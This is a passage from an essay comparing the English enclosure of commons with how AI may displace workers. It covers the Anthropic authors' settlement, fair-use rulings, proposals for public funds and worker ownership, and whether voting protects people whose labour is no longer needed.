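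Allotments helped the laborers who had them. Jeremy Burchardt collected data on 1,973 sites and found that allotments were critical in countering falling living standards in the rural south, according to the University of Reading's *Breaking new ground in allotment history*. A quarter of an acre could supply a family with potatoes and perhaps feed a pig, but it couldn't support a cow.

The commons got effective protection only after most of them had gone. In 1865 campaigners founded the Commons Preservation Society to stop landowners enclosing the commons around London. Its lawyers looked for wealthy people who had common rights and were willing to go to court, then timed the cases to get sympathetic judges, according to the Open Spaces Society's *Saving Open Spaces*. Parliament restricted enclosure around the capital by law in 1866, and Hampstead Heath and Wimbledon Common are still open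 to the public.

The campaign succeeded with the same kind of legal right that many small commoners had held a century earlier, but its litigants could pay for lawyers and city voters wanted somewhere to walk. The Foundation for Common Land's *Protecting Commons* describes how later laws shifted from enclosing land to managing it and giving the public access. That saved open space for Londoners but did nothing for the families who had once lived partly off commons elsewhere.

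### Authors' claims against AI companies

Among people who say AI companies have taken something from them, authors have the best legal position. On July 20, 2026, a federal court in California approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and the owners of books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement equals about 17 days of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026.

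Like an enclosure award, the settlement relies on formal proof. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works. To qualify, a book had to be registered for US copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Writers with unregistered books objected, but the court overruled them because the case included only listed works.

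These authors are better off than cottagers who grazed by custom, because the settlement left them able to sue. But US law generally doesn't allow fixed statutory damages for copying that began before the author registered the work. An author in this position would have to prove an actual loss, which might be little more than the price of a book.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,127 per claimed work after legal fees and other costs. If the publishing contract is still in force, the publisher usually gets half. Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the settlement list, worth about $21 million to the company at the original estimate of $3,000 a title. Some authors resented sharing the money, especially one whose publisher had failed to register three of her books. But half is still a larger share than cottagers who rented common rights from a landlord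 received at enclosure.

The authors were still waiting for their money in early September. Anthropic is paying into the fund in installments until 2027. Three law firms had filed two appeals over fees, and an author whose objections the court had overruled was also trying to appeal.

Anthropic is paying for pirated copies of books, but it may owe authors nothing for training AI on their work. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup had earlier ruled that companies could train AI on books they had bought legally. Under that rule, an author would receive one ordinary royalty, or nothing if the company bought a used copy.

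Other courts may disagree. On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used summaries of court decisions from the legal database Westlaw to build an AI search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use (copying that the law allows without permission). Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, welcomes the decision on behalf of copyright owners, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use.

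The ruling may not help novelists much. The court stressed that the case wasn't about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's product could also replace Westlaw, whereas a chatbot trained on a thriller doesn't usually replace the thriller.

A case against OpenAI in New York could matter more. In a brief filed in October, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that a market in training licenses already exists, so companies that train without paying deprive authors of income. If courts accept this, authors could receive regular payments instead of a single settlement. But Lachlan Williams (2026) reported on November 5 in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that American courts had not yet settled the question.

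### Workers without a claim

Employees whose work trains AI have a much weaker case. Under US copyright law, what they write as part of their job normally belongs to their employer, so any payment for it goes to the company. Meta's employees had no property right to sell, but they won the right to pause the recording of their keystrokes through a petition and bad publicity.

People who lose their jobs to AI generally have no claim against the company that made it, even if the company trained it on their work. In the United States, they can get the same unemployment benefits as anyone else, usually for up to 26 weeks. Graduates who never found a first job usually don't qualify, although the payroll data suggest that young people trying to enter occupations exposed to AI have lost the most so far.

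The Hammonds pointed out that a villager's children would have inherited the use of the common, so enclosure deprived later generations too. Even a cottager who received a fair price in 1790 had probably spent it by the time his grandchildren needed grazing. Likewise, a payment to today's translators would not help someone who would have become a translator in 2035.

Compensation based on copyright therefore misses most of the possible losses. A retired novelist with six registered books could receive thousands of dollars without losing any income, while a paralegal who loses a $60,000 job receives nothing from the AI company. In Baker and Conning's terms, τ, the share of the loss that the winners repay, could be well above 1 for the novelist and is 0 for the paralegal.

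### Public funds, taxes and worker ownership

A public fund could pay everyone, whether or not they can prove a claim. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman proposed that large companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. The fund would distribute its income and the revenue from a tax on private land to all adult citizens.

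An annual levy of 2.5 percent on the value of the largest American companies wouldn't yet replace many wages. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* counts 11 American companies worth at least $1 trillion each. On $11 trillion, the levy would raise $275 billion a year, or about $1,000 per American adult. The companies are worth more than $11 trillion in total, and their value could grow a great deal if AI replaced much of the workforce. But paying each adult $20,000 a year would take about 20 times as much money.

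Another objection is that a government that depends on AI companies' share prices has a reason not to regulate them strictly. Voters would also have to defend the fund from politicians who wanted to spend it on something else. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help cover a budget deficit.

A tax on AI companies' profits could miss most of the gains from AI, because those gains may go to the companies' customers. In the earlier example, an accounting firm saved $280 on each tax return while the AI company made about $2. A 50% tax on that profit would raise $1 for every $300 of lost pay. A higher tax on all corporate profits could reach the accounting firm's saving, unless competition had already forced the firm to pass it on to clients. The government would then need to tax spending to reach it. Any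 of these taxes could also discourage investment that would have made people better off.

In the New Republic article, Paolo Natali argues that displaced workers should own the capital that replaces them. He thinks retraining and cash payments help only temporarily, and that "a check can replace a paycheck" but not the identity that came with the work. Owning shares wouldn't replace that identity either. A better argument for ownership is that it is harder to take away than a benefit. Laborers discovered how vulnerable benefits were when Parliament cut poor relief.

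It is less clear what the workers should own. A paralegal's law firm might gain nothing from AI if its clients demanded lower fees, so shares in the firm would be a poor substitute for a salary. Shares in AI companies could also fall sharply if free models caught up. A broad fund would spread these risks, but then there would be little reason to limit it to workers who could prove AI had replaced them.

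People who need cash may also have to sell what they receive as compensation. Many cottagers sold the small plots they got at enclosure because they couldn't afford the fences, and a laid-off worker might sell shares to pay the rent. The government could ban sales, as Mexico did with *ejido* land, but Mexico's experience shows that such bans can make it harder for people to move away.

Natali also doubts that workers can easily organize to demand any of this. Software engineers rarely think of themselves as labor, and AI may eliminate their jobs before they start to. His example is an engineer who now supervises AI agents instead of writing code and seems proud of the change.

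### Whether having the vote is enough

Almost every adult citizen in the United States and Europe can vote, unlike in England when Parliament passed the enclosure Acts. If AI put millions of office workers out of work, politicians would need their support at the next election. Voters could also demand compensation that no court would order.

However, a call-center worker in Manila could lose her job to an American model, and because she can't vote in the United States, she would have no say over the company or its taxes. Her own government could tax local businesses that use AI, but most of the profit might be in another country. Her position resembles a cottager's more than an American accountant's does. Workers in China, which has many of the leading AI companies, can't vote their government out.

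Even people who can vote may have less political power if nobody needs their work. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine compare advanced AI to oil in countries whose rulers depend on oil money. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI produced most of the revenue, that reason would weaken, and companies would also have less reason to treat workers well. The US federal government now gets more than 80 percent of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, most of which people pay out of their wages.

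*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond taxes. Companies have needed people as workers and customers, and governments have needed them as officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, people could lose influence even if elections continue and no AI rebels. Losses in one area could also speed up losses in another, for example if rich AI companies used their money to shape the law.

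English history offers some support for this. Farmers in grain districts used poor relief to keep laborers nearby until the harvest. If a machine had done the harvesting, they would have had much less reason to support those laborers through the winter.

The unrest at Otmoor, a large common in Oxfordshire, shows why it matters that a government needs people to enforce its decisions. In September 1830, villagers tore down the fences around land that landowners had enclosed fifteen years earlier. Cavalrymen arrested more than sixty of them and took 44 to Oxford, where a crowd at a fair attacked the escort and freed them all. A jury later convicted some of the villagers but unanimously asked for mercy, and the longest sentence was four months. The magistrates asked the government for soldiers and wanted them replaced regularly to avoid an "undue connexion between the people and the Military,"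 a concern they would not have had with drones.

Poor relief also provides evidence on the other side, since people evidently supported neighbors they didn't need. For most of the 17th century, the main recipients were old people, widows and children, who had little labor to offer and no vote. Spending per person rose 84 percent in real terms between 1696 and 1750, largely because parishes paid higher pensions, especially to the elderly. But total spending was only about 1 percent of national income.

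Retired people today are a stronger counterexample. Most no longer work, yet governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote in large numbers. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund instead of letting a small elite take it. Norway's case suggests that a government can stay accountable when much of its revenue doesn't come from wages, provided its institutions are already strong.

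Drago and Laine could answer that pensioners are a minority in countries that still depend on other people's work. Pensioners also have working children who want them looked after and expect the same treatment later. Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, police and army. No democracy has yet had a majority of adults whose work nobody needed, so neither example can show that voting alone would protect such a majority.

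The argument about leverage also assumes that AI can replace most workers, including those who enforce the law. Current employment data don't show that it can. While employers and governments still depend on workers, voters can use elections to set up public funds or taxes. English farm laborers had no such opportunity, because most of the men among them got the vote only in 1884, after Parliament had passed nearly all of the enclosure Acts.
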